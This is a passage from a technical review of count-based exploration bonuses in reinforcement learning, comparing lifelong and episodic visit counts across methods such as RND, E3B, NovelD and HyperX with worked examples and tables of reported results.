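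Without a correction, the network can wrongly assign an enormous count to a state very unlike its training data, because its output for such a state tends to be near zero. Lobel and colleagues therefore add the output of a second network with fixed random weights, scaled so that an unfamiliar state starts with a count of about 1. Without this correction, an explorer would miss some new places, but an agent that used the count to decide when to be cautious would be most confident in the states it knew least about.

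Lobel and colleagues checked the coin-flipping network's estimates against true counts in a 42-by-42 grid, which the agent saw only as images. After 100,000 steps, the network's bonuses were close to the true 1/√N. A density model of the kind used for pseudo-counts gave the same bonus to states visited once and states visited 25 times. RND's bonuses were much more scattered, and for often-visited states they fell faster than 1/√N. This test is more relevant to what an agent knows than most exploration results, because it measures the count's accuracy directly. When used as an exploration bonus, the network beat RND on six of nine robot-arm tasks and tied on one, but the two scored about the same in the standard version of Montezuma's Revenge.

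### Coin flips in language-model training

A language model produces a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the state is the whole text so far. If each response is an episode, no state can occur twice in it, so an exact episodic count is always zero. A useful count has to cover many responses and group similar texts. Three recent methods do this with coin-flipping networks that take the language model's internal representation of the text as input.

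Bai and colleagues' method, COPO, trains a model to give responses that people prefer. *Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents MERCI, which trains models to solve mathematics problems and write database queries. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents LPC-MCTS, which uses the count to guide a tree search, in which a model tries many partial solutions and decides which to extend. All three methods use the count to explore, but they count over different histories.

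| Method | What it counts | History behind the count |
|---|---|---|
| COPO | Pairs of a prompt and a response | Responses from the previous iteration's model, in a training run of three iterations |
| MERCI | Each position in a response | Responses from the starting model, then every step of reinforcement learning |
| LPC-MCTS | Steps of reasoning | All prompts and all training steps; the count is frozen once training ends |

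COPO's theory assumes that data accumulate from the start, but its practice is narrower. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which tests how well a model follows instructions, one model reached a win rate of 27.2 per cent in COPO's best iteration, compared with 22.2 per cent for the same training without the bonus. For a second model, the figures were 35.5 and 33.9 per cent. Bai and colleagues found that one model's responses became longer in the last iteration, possibly because longer texts look more novel.

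MERCI treats 1/N as a variance and sums it over a response before taking the square root. If each of 100 positions has a variance of 1 and the errors are independent, the total has a standard deviation of 10, whereas adding the standard deviations would give 100. On six mathematics tests, MERCI raised average accuracy from 40.5 to 42.2 per cent with one training algorithm and from 42.2 to 44.9 with another. Adding standard deviations instead gave 41.9 with the first algorithm, so most of that gain doesn't depend on summing variances.

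LPC-MCTS comes closer to comparing fresh and lifelong counts. Standard tree search starts counting from zero for every problem, whereas LPC-MCTS uses a count accumulated over all of training and does not update it during the test. Switching to this count, without changing the trained model, raised average accuracy on five mathematics competitions by 3.8 percentage points for one model and 2.7 for another. But the switch also made similar branches share a count, while standard search treats two wordings of the same approach as separate branches and explores both. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to this sharing. Because the two changes were made together, the experiment doesn't show how much the longer history contributed.

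MERCI and LPC-MCTS also have an imperfect record of past visits. Both keep their network's weights throughout training, but they train the network on newly collected samples, so new flips can gradually overwrite old ones. For example, if a running average gives each new flip a weight of 1 per cent, its expected square settles at 0.005, which corresponds to a count of 199 however many visits there have been. Results from LPC-MCTS hint at such overwriting. True counts cannot fall, but after 16 updates on one branch of reasoning, the estimated counts of different branches fell by 3.2 per cent, while those of similar branches rose by 5.5 per cent.

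### When visits and knowledge come apart

A count describes the data an agent has collected, but what the agent knows also depends on what its network has learned from that data and retained. Neural networks tend to lose old skills when they train on new data, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. An agent might visit the room 10,000 times, spend the next ten million steps elsewhere, and then handle the room badly, even though N would still be at least 10,000.

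Fang and colleagues propose an exploration method that separates the two parts of the problem. It resembles RND, except that the target for each state is a new sample at every visit from a normal distribution with a fixed mean and variance σ². The best prediction after n visits is the average of the n samples, and its expected squared error is σ²/n. The bonus is the squared distance between the network's actual prediction and the true mean. Up to a constant factor, it can't exceed the sum of σ²/n and the squared distance between the network's prediction and the best one. The first term depends only on the number of visits. The second is large when the network has not yet fit its data or has since lost what it learned, and a count contains no information about it.

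A count that decays gradually, as RECODE's does, matches forgetting better than one that never falls or one that restarts with every episode. An agent that was in the room a minute before a reset has probably forgotten nothing about it. If each step multiplies the count by 0.999999 and the agent spends 1 per cent of its time in the room, the count levels off at 10,000. If the agent then stops going there, the count takes 6.9 million steps to fall below ten, or about 256 Atari episodes of the maximum length. Under a rule that treats states with counts below ten as unfamiliar, the agent would become cautious about the room again at that point, whereas with an episodic count it would do so after every reset. Decay also helps when the environment changes, as with the jammed door, because old evidence gradually loses weight.

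The decay rate is hard to choose. Saade and colleagues use decay to remove clusters that are outdated because the embedding has changed, and the rate that suits this purpose need not match the rate at which a policy forgets. A simpler rule is to count only the data on which the policy still trains. If the policy learns only from the last million steps, a count over those steps is a reasonable guide to what it has had the chance to retain. Old states could then reappear as new, which Lobel and colleagues treat as a fault in an exploration bonus, but this would be partly justified in a measure of knowledge.

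Networks can also generalize to places the agent has never visited. An agent that has learned to open one door may be able to open the next, but the new door's exact count is still zero. The elliptical formula allows for this. Suppose the room has the embedding (1, 0) and an unvisited corridor has (0.8, 0.6). After 10,000 visits to the room, with λ = 1, the corridor's variance is 0.64/10,001 + 0.36/1, or about 0.36, compared with 1 for a state that shares no features with the room. Further visits to the room can't reduce the corridor's variance below 0.36, because they provide no data about the second feature.

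But an embedding that leaves out a hole in the corridor's floor, as NGU's might leave out an oncoming car, could give the corridor the same vector as the room and a variance of 0.0001. Zhang and colleagues avoid a related mistake in their analysis of tree search. Their proof lets equivalent actions share a count when the algorithm decides where to explore, but it bases the error of each action's average reward only on that action's own samples, which can be fewer than the shared count.

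Another way to deal with both problems is to replace the count with the disagreement among the networks in a deep ensemble. If what the networks learned elsewhere carries over, they should agree even on a state that none of them has trained on. If later training has overwritten what they knew, they will probably disagree again, though nothing guarantees it. They can also all make the same mistake, so agreement does not prove knowledge. Caron and colleagues list such ensembles as one practical way to approximate information gain.

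The main drawback of ensembles is the computation they require. Zhang and colleagues reject them for MERCI because training several large language models would be too expensive. RND needs less computation and can substitute for an ensemble to the extent that Zanger and colleagues' idealised theorem holds for real networks. Using disagreement instead of counts doesn't justify resetting the measure each episode. The networks in an ensemble keep their weights from one episode to the next, so their disagreement reflects everything they have learned and retained. To measure uncertainty as an episodic count does, one would have to retrain them from scratch in every episode.

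## The case for starting the count afresh each episode

What an agent learned in earlier episodes helps only if it still applies. Suppose a household robot works in a different house every episode. After ten thousand kitchens, its lifelong count of kitchen visits is very high, but it knows no more about the next house's floor plan, such as which door leads to the cellar, than it knew about the first. An episodic count tracks the robot's ignorance of the house much better, because it starts at zero at the front door and rises as the robot looks around.

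Like the case for the lifelong count, this argument is about what the agent knows, but the experiments that support it are about exploration. They show that when the environment changes between episodes, a bonus that restarts each episode often works where a lifelong one fails.

### A new context in every episode

A contextual Markov decision process (CMDP) is an MDP with a context, c, which the environment draws at random at the start of each episode and keeps fixed until the end. Both the start state and the results of actions may depend on c. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, averaged over contexts. Henaff and colleagues give two typical cases. The context may be the random seed that generates a map, so that the number of contexts is practically unlimited, or it may be which simulated house the agent is in, usually one of between 20 and 1,000. Researchers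 call an environment with only one context, such as an Atari game, a singleton.

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, write the state of a CMDP as a pair, s = (c, s′), where c is the context and s′ is the part that changes during the episode, such as the agent's position. If the agent counts whole states and no context returns, all visits to a state fall within one episode, so the lifelong count N equals the episodic count N_e. The counts differ only if a context returns or if the agent counts features that leave the context out. For example, a lifelong count of map coordinates adds together visits to the same coordinates on different maps, even though those squares may have nothing else in common.

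A lifelong bonus can therefore fail in two opposite ways when maps change. *RIDE* (Raileanu and Rocktäschel, 2020) describes agents that treat two states as different because of irrelevant details such as wall texture. Almost everything then looks new, and the bonus is too uniform to guide the agent. According to *Go Beyond Imagination* (2023), such an agent gets trapped around newly generated states. If an agent counts coordinates instead, every square looks familiar after enough maps. If an agent used these counts to judge what it knows, the first would make it too cautious and the second would make it overconfident.

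### RIDE and E3B

Raileanu and Rocktäschel designed RIDE for environments that generate a new map for every episode. Its bonus is

‖φ(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_t)‖ / √N_e(s_{t+1}),

where φ is a learned embedding and N_e includes the current visit. The numerator is the distance between two successive embeddings, so the agent earns more for actions that change a lot, such as opening a door. With the numerator alone, it could collect rewards indefinitely by opening and closing the same door. The denominator prevents this. If each change has size 1, the first visit to the open-door state earns 1, the fourth earns 0.5 and the hundredth earns 0.1. In a set of grid mazes called MiniGrid, RIDE was the only one of five methods to solve the hardest tasks. The others included a lifelong count and RND, but RIDE differs from them in its numerator as well as in its count, so this result alone doesn't show that the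 reset helped.

Henaff, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses*, removed the episodic count from the bonuses used by RIDE, NovelD and AGAC. All three methods then failed to learn a MiniGrid task that they could solve with the count. The methods' designers had presented it as a minor addition.

The same paper introduced E3B, which applies the elliptical formula from the previous section to the current episode. In MiniHack, a set of small dungeon tasks based on the game NetHack, each observation includes a clock, so no observation repeats within an episode. NovelD's count of full observations was therefore always 1, and the method performed poorly. E3B's embedding, like Never Give Up's, tends to leave out details like the clock, and E3B did better than the other methods across 16 MiniHack tasks.

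Henaff and colleagues also ran E3B with the sum taken over the agent's whole lifetime, and it did significantly worse. This is a particularly clean test of the reset because the embedding method and the formula stayed the same. Wang et al. (2023), in *Revisiting Intrinsic Reward for Exploration in Procedurally Generated Environments*, reached a similar result by testing the two kinds of reward separately. Agents given only episodic rewards matched or beat earlier methods that combined both, while agents given only lifelong rewards made hardly any progress. But Wang et al. also found that the lifelong reward did not accurately reflect how novel states were, so some of its failure may come from poor measurement rather than from the longer history.

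### Positions, corridors and messages

Henaff and colleagues' 2023 study used simpler bonuses, which make the results easier to interpret. In one MiniHack task, MultiRoom, the agent has to cross a series of rooms to reach a goal, where it earns its only reward. The episode ends if it touches the lava walls. Without a bonus, agents score close to zero.

Both bonuses in this experiment were based on how often the agent had visited each map coordinate. The lifelong bonus was 1/√N. The episodic bonus was 1 for the first visit to a square in an episode and 0 after that, which worked better than 1/√N_e. Each episode used a map drawn at random from a fixed set, and the researchers varied the size of the set. The table gives the average reward over five training runs, with the standard deviation.

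| Number of maps | Lifelong bonus | Episodic bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 ± 0.00 | 0.83 ± 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.59 ± 0.32 | 0.92 ± 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.23 ± 0.39 | 0.98 ± 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.02 ± 0.06 | 0.78 ± 0.17 |
| Endless | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.87 ± 0.10 |

The lifelong bonus worked better and more consistently than the episodic bonus with one map, but was useless with ten. Visits to the top-left corner of one map use up the bonus for the top-left corner of every other map, including the map where that corner contains the goal. The lifelong bonus also failed in two variants of the task. Its score fell from 0.72 with one map to −0.23 with endless maps when there were locked doors, and from 0.99 to 0.00 when there were moving monsters. The episodic bonus's score barely changed in either variant.

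The lifelong bonus did better on a second task, Corridors, which has a single map with several dead ends. It scored 0.96, while the episodic bonus averaged 0.10, with large differences between runs. Henaff and colleagues explain this with an idealised case of ten corridors, where only one has a reward at its end and walking down any of them takes a whole episode. Every corridor then earns the same episodic bonus, so the agent has no reason to try a different one, and its chance of settling on the right one is one in ten. Under a lifelong bonus, the bonus for a corridor shrinks with repeated visits, so the agent moves on to another.

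In the third experiment, the agent counted the short text messages that MiniHack displays, for example when a door opens or the agent finds a key. In MultiRoom with endless maps, counting messages instead of positions raised the lifelong bonus's score from 0.00 to 0.99 and lowered the episodic bonus's score from 0.87 to 0.59. In KeyRoom, where the agent has to find a key and unlock a door and their positions change every time, the lifelong bonus scored 0.97 with messages and the episodic bonus scored 0.89. A lifelong count can therefore guide exploration on maps that never repeat, if it counts something that means the same thing on every map.

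### How much a feature's value varies

Henaff and colleagues explain all these results in terms of value, the total reward the agent can expect from a state if it acts as well as possible. Let ψ(s) be the feature of state s that the agent counts, such as a position or a message. For a context c and a feature z, they define V_c(z) as the lowest value among the states with feature z that the agent can reach in c. In their illustration for positions in MultiRoom, the value of a square k steps from the goal is 0.9^k, which is 0.35 at ten steps and 0.015 at forty. A new map moves the goal and changes these values everywhere, but a message that a door has opened indicates progress on any map.

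A lifelong bonus leads the agent to try one set of features after another and to abandon each as it becomes familiar. If features have similar values in all contexts, the agent will eventually reach ones that are valuable in all of them, and the environment's reward will keep it there. If their values vary, the agent may use up the bonus for a feature before an episode in which that feature matters. An episodic bonus encourages the agent to cover everything in every episode. This works wherever the goal is, as long as the episode is long enough, which it isn't in the example with ten corridors.

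Henaff and colleagues measure the variation with the cosine similarity between the values in two randomly drawn contexts, which equals 1 if the values have the same pattern. On endless maps, the average similarity was 0.198 for positions in MultiRoom, 0.951 for messages in MultiRoom and 0.991 for messages in KeyRoom. The lifelong bonus failed in the first case and succeeded in the other two, as the explanation predicts.

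They also report that as the number of maps rose, similarity fell along with the lifelong bonus's score, from 1.000 for one map to 0.465 for three, 0.358 for five and 0.278 for ten. These figures add little support, because they follow from the number of maps. With ten maps, two random draws give the same map one time in ten, and its similarity to itself is 1. Otherwise they give different maps, whose similarity averages about 0.198. The overall average is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.198 = 0.278, as reported, and the same calculation gives the figures for three and five maps. The comparison between positions and messages is better evidence, since the supply of maps is endless in both cases.

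### From grids to images

The same pattern appears when agents see images. Henaff and colleagues trained agents in Habitat, a simulator with realistic copies of real buildings. They used 800 buildings and only the exploration bonus, then measured how much of the floor area the agents saw in buildings they had never entered. E3B did well, while RND and another lifelong bonus did poorly. In Montezuma's Revenge, which is the same in every episode, RND did well and E3B did poorly.

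An episodic bonus can still work in a single context. In the 2022 paper, E3B solved two tasks with rare rewards in VizDoom, a three-dimensional game whose map did not change. The agent may have had time to explore most of the map in each episode. Resets can also help in a fixed maze by keeping familiar routes rewarding. *ELEMENT* (2024) plots episodic and lifelong rewards in a maze of 20 by 20 squares with episodes of 700 steps. The episodic reward stayed high along whole routes, including the squares near the start, which the agent has to cross to reach less familiar ones. This fits Badia and colleagues' argument for rewarding returns to familiar places.

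These experiments measure reward or area explored rather than measuring knowledge directly, and the researchers did not compare the counts with the agent's errors. The success of the episodic bonus is evidence that a low episodic count does not always mean ignorance. After training on endless maps, the agent in MultiRoom could reach the goal on most maps it had never seen, so it must have learned a good deal about rooms and lava. Yet its episodic count for every square was zero at the start of each episode. Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, likewise object that episodic rewards don't separate familiar regions from uncertain ones.

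### Ignorance of the rules and ignorance of this house

An agent may not know the general rules, such as that lava is deadly or that keys open doors. It learns these over many episodes and stores them in its network's weights, which survive a reset. It may also not know the current context, such as where the key is on this map. It learns that during the episode and has to store it in some form of memory, because the weights usually change too slowly. Knowledge of the context is no longer useful once the context changes.

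Ghosh and colleagues show the difference in a small experiment. In each episode, the agent has to name the piece of clothing in a picture. It loses one point for each wrong answer and then guesses again with the same picture. A standard agent learned to name its training pictures on the first attempt, but when it got a new picture wrong, it repeated that answer until the episode ended. An agent that ruled out each wrong answer and tried its next best guess did equally well on the training pictures and better on new ones. The ability to recognise clothes is general knowledge and belongs in the weights, whereas the list of ruled-out answers is knowledge of this context, which grows with each guess and is no use for the next picture.

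The first kind of ignorance can also cause the second. In another of their examples, a robot has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. A hand-drawn map at the entrance shows where they are, but the robot has trained in only a few zoos and may misread a new map. It can find the otters 95 per cent of the time by looking through the enclosure windows, so that is the better strategy unless it reads new maps more reliably than that. A robot trained in ten zoos and one trained in ten thousand both arrive with an episodic count of zero, but the second probably has a much better idea of where to go.

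The sticking door from the previous section shows how the two kinds of ignorance combine. Suppose every house has its own lock, and the rate at which doors open varies between houses with standard deviation τ. The agent has been in so many houses that it knows the average rate and τ very accurately. Before it tries the door in a new house, its best guess is the average, and the typical error of that guess is τ. After n tries in this house, each with noise of variance σ², the precisions add up as before, and the variance of its estimate is

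1 / (1/τ² + n/σ²).

The formula no longer includes the lifelong count N because the agent can't learn anything about this lock from further houses. It depends instead on n, the number of tries in the current house, which is the episodic count N_e. The table gives the typical error for an average opening rate of 0.5.

| How opening rates vary between houses | On arrival | After 5 tries | After 20 tries |
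|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly at all (τ = 0.01) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Moderately (τ = 0.20) | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely (τ = 0.29) | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

If the locks are nearly identical, the agent starts each episode knowing almost everything it needs, and restarting the count would badly understate its knowledge. If every rate is equally likely, the agent starts as ignorant as the untrained Bayesian learner in the previous section, with the same error of 0.29. In the intermediate case, it starts with an error of 0.20, but a lifelong count of 10,000 tries would suggest an error of at most 0.005, and an episodic count of zero would suggest that the agent knows nothing about doors. The case for starting afresh therefore depends on how much contexts differ in the quantity the agent needs to know, so the same agent may need a fresh count for the locks and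 a lifelong count for the lava.

### Counting states together with beliefs

An agent that can't observe its context directly can keep a belief b, which is a probability distribution over the contexts it might be in, and update it with each observation. In *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Zintgraf, Feng and colleagues (2020) propose measuring the novelty of the state s and the belief together, a pair they call a hyper-state. Their method, HyperX, uses these pairs as input to RND. RND trains on every pair the agent meets throughout training, so it remains a lifelong measure. But the belief starts afresh with each new context, and a familiar room can count as new again when the agent's belief changes.

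Zintgraf and colleagues illustrate this with three rooms in a row and three hidden goals worth 1, 10 and 100 points. The first and third goals are in the middle room, and the second is in an outer one. Each goal becomes available only after the agent has reached the previous one. The agent can see its own position but not which goals are available. Without a bonus, it learned to find the first goal and stay there. With a bonus for new positions, it found the second goal but never the third, because the bonus for the middle room had become too small to draw it back. With HyperX, finding the second goal changed the agent's belief, which made the middle room novel again, so the agent went back and found the third.

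Another test used a simulated running robot. In each episode, the robot earns rewards for running in one direction, either forwards or backwards, but only after it has gone some distance from the start, so it can't tell at first which direction is rewarded. The researchers gave the agent the exact belief, which was 50:50 until it received an informative reward and certain afterwards. The average return was −3.0 without a bonus, −3.6 with a bonus for new beliefs alone, 639 with a bonus for new states, and 824 with a bonus for new state-belief pairs. Agents given a bonus only for new states left the central zone, but after going the wrong way they tended to return to it and stay there.

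In most environments the agent has to learn how to form beliefs, and its early beliefs mean very little. When HyperX learned its beliefs in the running task, it scored only 462 with the bonus for new pairs alone, because the agent treated situations as sufficiently explored too soon. Adding a second bonus, for states where the belief model made poor predictions, raised the score to 820. A cautious agent that relied on the first bonus alone would stop being careful when its beliefs were least reliable.

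Counting pairs also distinguishes a reset from a change of context. In one HyperX experiment, a four-legged robot had several episodes to find and revisit the same hidden goal. The agent kept its belief between episodes, and after finding the goal it went straight back there. An episodic count would have restarted at every reset and treated the path to the goal as new, although the agent knew where it led. A count meant to track knowledge of the context should therefore restart when the context changes, which may not happen at every reset.

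However, an agent can be familiar with a pair without knowing the context. In the running task, every episode starts in the same place with the same 50:50 belief. After thousands of episodes, this pair is as familiar as any, and the agent has had plenty of practice acting under uncertainty, but it still doesn't know which direction leads to the reward. The belief itself shows the agent's uncertainty about the context, because it gives the two possibilities equal probability. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) makes a similar distinction in its theory of exploration bonuses. It treats the agent's whole history as part of the state, so a bonus can reflect both the value of the information gathered so far and the value of the agent's position.

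### An agent that forgets the episode

An episodic count can measure knowledge of the context only if the agent remembers what it has seen in the episode. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* tests how much such memory matters for exploration. It pairs E3B with six neural networks, five of which keep a running summary of the episode, called a hidden state. The sixth has no memory and responds only to the current observation. E3B computes its bonus from the observation alone, so the bonus doesn't depend on what the network has retained.

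In one task, MysteryPath, the agent has to cross a grid along an invisible path. A step off the path sends the agent back to the start, but the path stays the same for the rest of the episode, so the agent can succeed by remembering where it went wrong. The table gives success rates, averaged over ten training runs.

| Network | No bonus | With E3B |
|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| LSTM | 0.14 | 0.17 |
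| Mamba-2 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| RetNet | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 0.17 | 0.63 |
| No memory | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The bonus more than tripled the success rates of RetNet and GatedDeltaNet, barely helped GRU and LSTM, and made the network without memory worse. If two of these agents have each stepped on the same false tile five times in an episode, their episodic counts are equal, but one may have learned to avoid the tile while the other is about to step on it again. For an agent without memory, the count rises during the episode while the agent remains just as ignorant of the path.

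Memory matters more when the agent has more to remember. In a second task, the agent has to look at an object near the start and later choose the matching branch of a junction. Without a bonus, GRU, LSTM and RetNet scored about 0.50, no better than chance. With E3B they reached 0.92, 0.98 and 0.91, since even the weaker memories could hold a single object. In a third task, the environment shows a sequence of symbols on a fixed schedule and the agent has to repeat it in reverse. The agent has nothing to explore, and the bonus made almost no difference.

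These are success rates, and the study did not examine what the hidden states contained. Zintgraf and colleagues tried to include the agent's memory in the count by using the hidden state as a stand-in for a belief. They tested this in the running task with an agent that has no explicit belief. The agent scored 477 with a bonus for pairs of state and hidden state and 463 with a bonus for states alone, both far below the 820 of the full HyperX method. A hidden state may contain what the agent has learned about its context, but in that experiment it was a poor substitute for a belief when measuring novelty.

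## The case for using both histories at once

Whether a lifelong or an episodic bonus works better depends on how much an agent's episodes have in common. Designers often don't know this in advance, especially if the agent counts features that it learns itself. Many researchers therefore multiply the two bonuses, so the agent gets the largest combined bonus for states that it has rarely visited in training and not yet visited in the current episode.

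All the experiments in this section are about exploration. Whether a combined bonus would also suit a cautious agent depends on what the bonus measures, which varies by formula.

### NovelD

An agent that earns RND's error as a bonus can collect a good deal of it by wandering around a region that it already half knows. Zhang, Xu and colleagues, in *NovelD* (2021), instead reward the increase in novelty from one state to the next. Their bonus is

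max[nov(s_{t+1}) − a·nov(s_t), 0] × 1[N_e(s_{t+1}) = 1],

where nov is RND's error, a lifelong measure, and a is a constant. The last factor is 1 on the first visit to a state in an episode and 0 on every later visit.

Zhang and colleagues compare two paths. On path A, the novelty of successive states is 1 and then 0.5 five times, so the agent never leaves the explored region. On path B it is 1, then 0.1 four times, and then 2, when the agent steps into unexplored territory. RND's bonuses add up to 3.5 for A and 3.4 for B, so the agent has no reason to prefer B. With a = 1, NovelD's bonuses add up to 0 for A and 1.9 for B. With a = 0.5, which worked best in the experiments, the totals are 1.0 and 2.1.

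The episodic factor stops the agent from being rewarded repeatedly for the same increase in novelty by stepping back and forth across the edge of the explored region. RIDE divides by √N_e for the same reason, but NovelD is stricter, since it gives no reward for a second visit in the same episode.

NovelD solved all the MiniGrid tasks that Zhang and colleagues tried within 120 million steps, while the other methods scored zero on half of them. Both parts of the formula contributed. Performance dropped when the researchers removed the episodic factor, and adding that factor to RND improved its performance, though RND still did much worse than NovelD. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the episodic factor. *Go Beyond Imagination* points out that NovelD's episodic count in MiniGrid uses the full state of the grid, including parts that the agent can't see.

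NovelD's bonus is a poor measure of what the agent knows. In the middle of an unexplored region, where every state has a novelty of 1, each step earns 0.5, the same as a step from a completely familiar state to one with a novelty of 0.5. If the agent leaves an unfamiliar state and comes straight back, the return earns 0. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* notes that NovelD, like E3B, scores single observations rather than what the agent remembers of the episode.

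### Multiplying two counts

Henaff and colleagues tested the simplest combination, which multiplies the two count bonuses from their earlier experiments:

1[N_e = 1] × 1/√N.

For the familiar room with 10,000 past visits, this bonus is 0.01 on the first entry of an episode and 0 on later entries. Never Give Up's clipped multiplier, by contrast, can raise the episodic bonus but never lower it.

The table shows the average reward over five training runs, along with the score of whichever single bonus did better on that task.

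| Task | Maps | Feature counted | Combined bonus | Better single bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRoom | Endless | Positions | 0.83 ± 0.04 | 0.87 (episodic) |
| Corridors | 1 | Positions | 0.91 ± 0.01 | 0.96 (lifelong) |
| KeyRoom | Endless | Messages | 0.99 ± 0.00 | 0.97 (lifelong) |
| MultiRoom | Endless | Messages | 0.97 ± 0.00 | 0.99 (lifelong) |

The combined bonus was best on only one task, but it scored within 0.05 of the better single bonus on the others. Choosing the wrong single bonus would have lowered the score far more, since the lifelong bonus scored 0.00 on the first task and the episodic bonus scored 0.10 on the second.

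In Corridors, walking down any corridor earns an episodic bonus of 1 at every step, so the product equals the lifelong bonus, which already worked there. In MultiRoom, the agent starts in different places on different maps, so over many episodes its visits spread fairly evenly over all positions. This makes 1/√N about the same everywhere, so the product is roughly the episodic bonus times a constant. This argument relies on varied starting points. If every episode began in the same corner, the bonus would shrink fastest near that corner, even on maps where the goal was there.

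When agents saw images, the product did not always come so close to the better bonus. In Montezuma's Revenge, E3B multiplied by RND nearly matched RND alone. In Habitat, a simulator of real buildings, the product beat RND but fell short of E3B alone. The lifelong factor carries little useful information about a new building, so multiplying by it probably distorts the episodic bonus.

*Go Beyond Imagination* also multiplies an episodic factor by a lifelong one, but its episodic factor is the growth of a memory that includes states the agent has not visited. At each step, a learned model predicts which observations the agent could reach with its next few actions, and both these predictions and the actual observation go into the memory. The bonus is the memory's growth times the lifelong factor, 1/√N. An agent that opens a door and sees an empty room has little reason to go in, because it can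 already predict what it would find. On three MiniGrid tasks, the product did best and the lifelong factor alone did worst. The episodic factor alone worked in MultiRoom but struggled in the two harder tasks.

### Why multiplying beat adding

Henaff and colleagues also combined E3B's episodic bonus with the lifelong bonuses from RND, NovelD and AGAC, one at a time, on 16 MiniHack tasks. They tried both a product and a weighted sum. None of the sums was meaningfully better than E3B alone, though they tried weights from 1 to 100,000 on the lifelong term. Multiplying E3B's bonus by RND's or NovelD's improved the median score by a large and statistically significant amount.

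They attribute this to the lifelong term shrinking during training while the episodic term resets each episode. They tracked both terms in four tasks. The lifelong term fell quickly at first, then more slowly. The episodic term fell while the embedding was settling, rose as the agent learned to earn it, and fell again once the agent found the task's own reward.

Suppose two states are both new to the episode and each has an episodic bonus of 1. Early in training their lifelong bonuses are 0.5 and 0.1, and later both are a hundred times smaller.

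| | Early in training | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.5 and 1.1 | 1.005 and 1.001 |
| Product | 0.5 and 0.1 | 0.005 and 0.001 |

The sum soon becomes almost the same for both states, whereas the product is always five times as large for the rarer state. The product becomes very small, but Henaff and colleagues divide the bonus by its running standard deviation, which brings it back to a useful size. Putting a larger weight on the lifelong term doesn't fix the sum. A weight of 100 would restore the totals of 1.5 and 1.1 later in training, but early on the totals would be 51 and 11, and the episodic term would hardly matter.

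Adding the two rewards can work if their scales are kept under control. *ELEMENT* rescales both to between 0 and 1, then adds them with a weight of 0.5 on the lifelong one. It covered more ground than four other methods, including Never Give Up and RND, in all five environments tested. In one environment, a four-legged robot starts at the centre of a plane. With the episodic reward alone, the robot went in a single direction, since that gives the most variety within an episode. With the lifelong reward alone, it avoided directions it had already tried but didn't go far in any of them. With both, it went out in all directions. *ELEMENT* doesn't compare its sum with a product, so it shows only that the problem of shrinking scales can be fixed.

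The choice of episodic bonus matters too. When Henaff and colleagues replaced E3B's bonus with Never Give Up's nearest-neighbour bonus and multiplied it by NovelD's lifelong term, the combination performed considerably worse. They suggest that a single feature with large values can dominate the nearest-neighbour distances, whereas E3B rescales each feature.

### Conditional Information Gain

A product of two bonuses is a rule of thumb, and nothing in it guarantees that the result measures how much the agent will learn. Joseph and colleagues derived a combination from information theory in May 2026. Let w stand for the unknown facts about how the environment works, D for all the data the agent has stored, and s_1 to s_T for the states in one run. The quantity of interest is the information that the run provides about w, given D. By the chain rule, it splits exactly into one term per step:

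I(w; s_1, …, s_T | D) = Σ I(w; s_t | s_1, …, s_{t−1}, D).

Each term depends on both the stored data D and the earlier steps of the run. Suppose a lock has one of four mechanisms, all equally likely given D, so there are 2 bits to learn. Turning the handle rules out two mechanisms and gives 1 bit. Turning it again gives 0 bits. Turning the key separates the remaining two and gives the other bit. A bonus that scored each action against D alone would credit 3 bits, more than there are to learn. A bonus based on the run alone would give the same credit whether or not the agent already understood the mechanism.

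The exact terms are too hard to compute for deep networks, so Joseph and colleagues approximate them with an ensemble of five networks, which all train on the stored data. Given a state and an action, each network predicts the next state as a vector. At step t, let δ_k(t) be the difference between network k's prediction and the average prediction. Then define

K_jt = the average over the five networks of δ_k(j)·δ_k(t).

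K_tt measures how much the networks disagree at step t. For two different steps, K_jt is large if the networks disagree in the same pattern at both, which suggests that the outcome of step j would also settle much of the disagreement at step t. The reward is

r_t = log(K_tt + n − kᵀ(K_{<t} + nI)⁻¹k).

The lifelong part is K_tt, because the networks have learned from all the stored data. The noise floor, n, is an estimate of how much of the outcome is random. The agent computes it from the average prediction's errors on past data, and it reduces the influence of disagreements that are small compared with the noise. The last term measures redundancy with the earlier steps of the run. Its vector k lists K_jt for every earlier step j, and the matrix K_{<t} contains the K values between earlier steps.

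The table works through the formula with n = 1 and natural logarithms.

| Step | K_tt | Redundancy | Value inside the logarithm | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First look at a poorly understood state | 9 | 0 | 10 | 2.30 |
| Second look at the same state | 9 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 0.64 |
| Third look at the same state | 9 | 8.5 | 1.5 | 0.39 |
| Another poorly understood state, with an unrelated pattern of disagreement | 9 | 0 | 10 | 2.30 |
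| A well-understood state | 0.1 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.10 |

For the second look, k is 9 and K_{<t} + n is 10, so the redundancy is 9 × 9/10, or 8.1. After m earlier looks at this state, the value inside the logarithm is 1 + 1/(1/9 + m). The fraction 1/(1/9 + m) is the previous section's formula for the sticking lock, with a prior variance of 9 and a noise variance of 1. The redundancy term therefore subtracts the uncertainty that the agent would lose if it learned from each earlier look.

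The approximation limits the available reward, because identifying which of five networks is right yields at most 2.3 bits of information. A single observation can provide all of it, which would leave nothing to reward at later steps. Joseph and colleagues avoid this by reducing the full table of disagreements between each pair of steps, which has one entry for every pair of vector components, to the single number K_jt. The reward is then no longer a strict bound on information gain, but without this simplification their agent soon stopped making progress in a maze.

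### Results on twelve tasks

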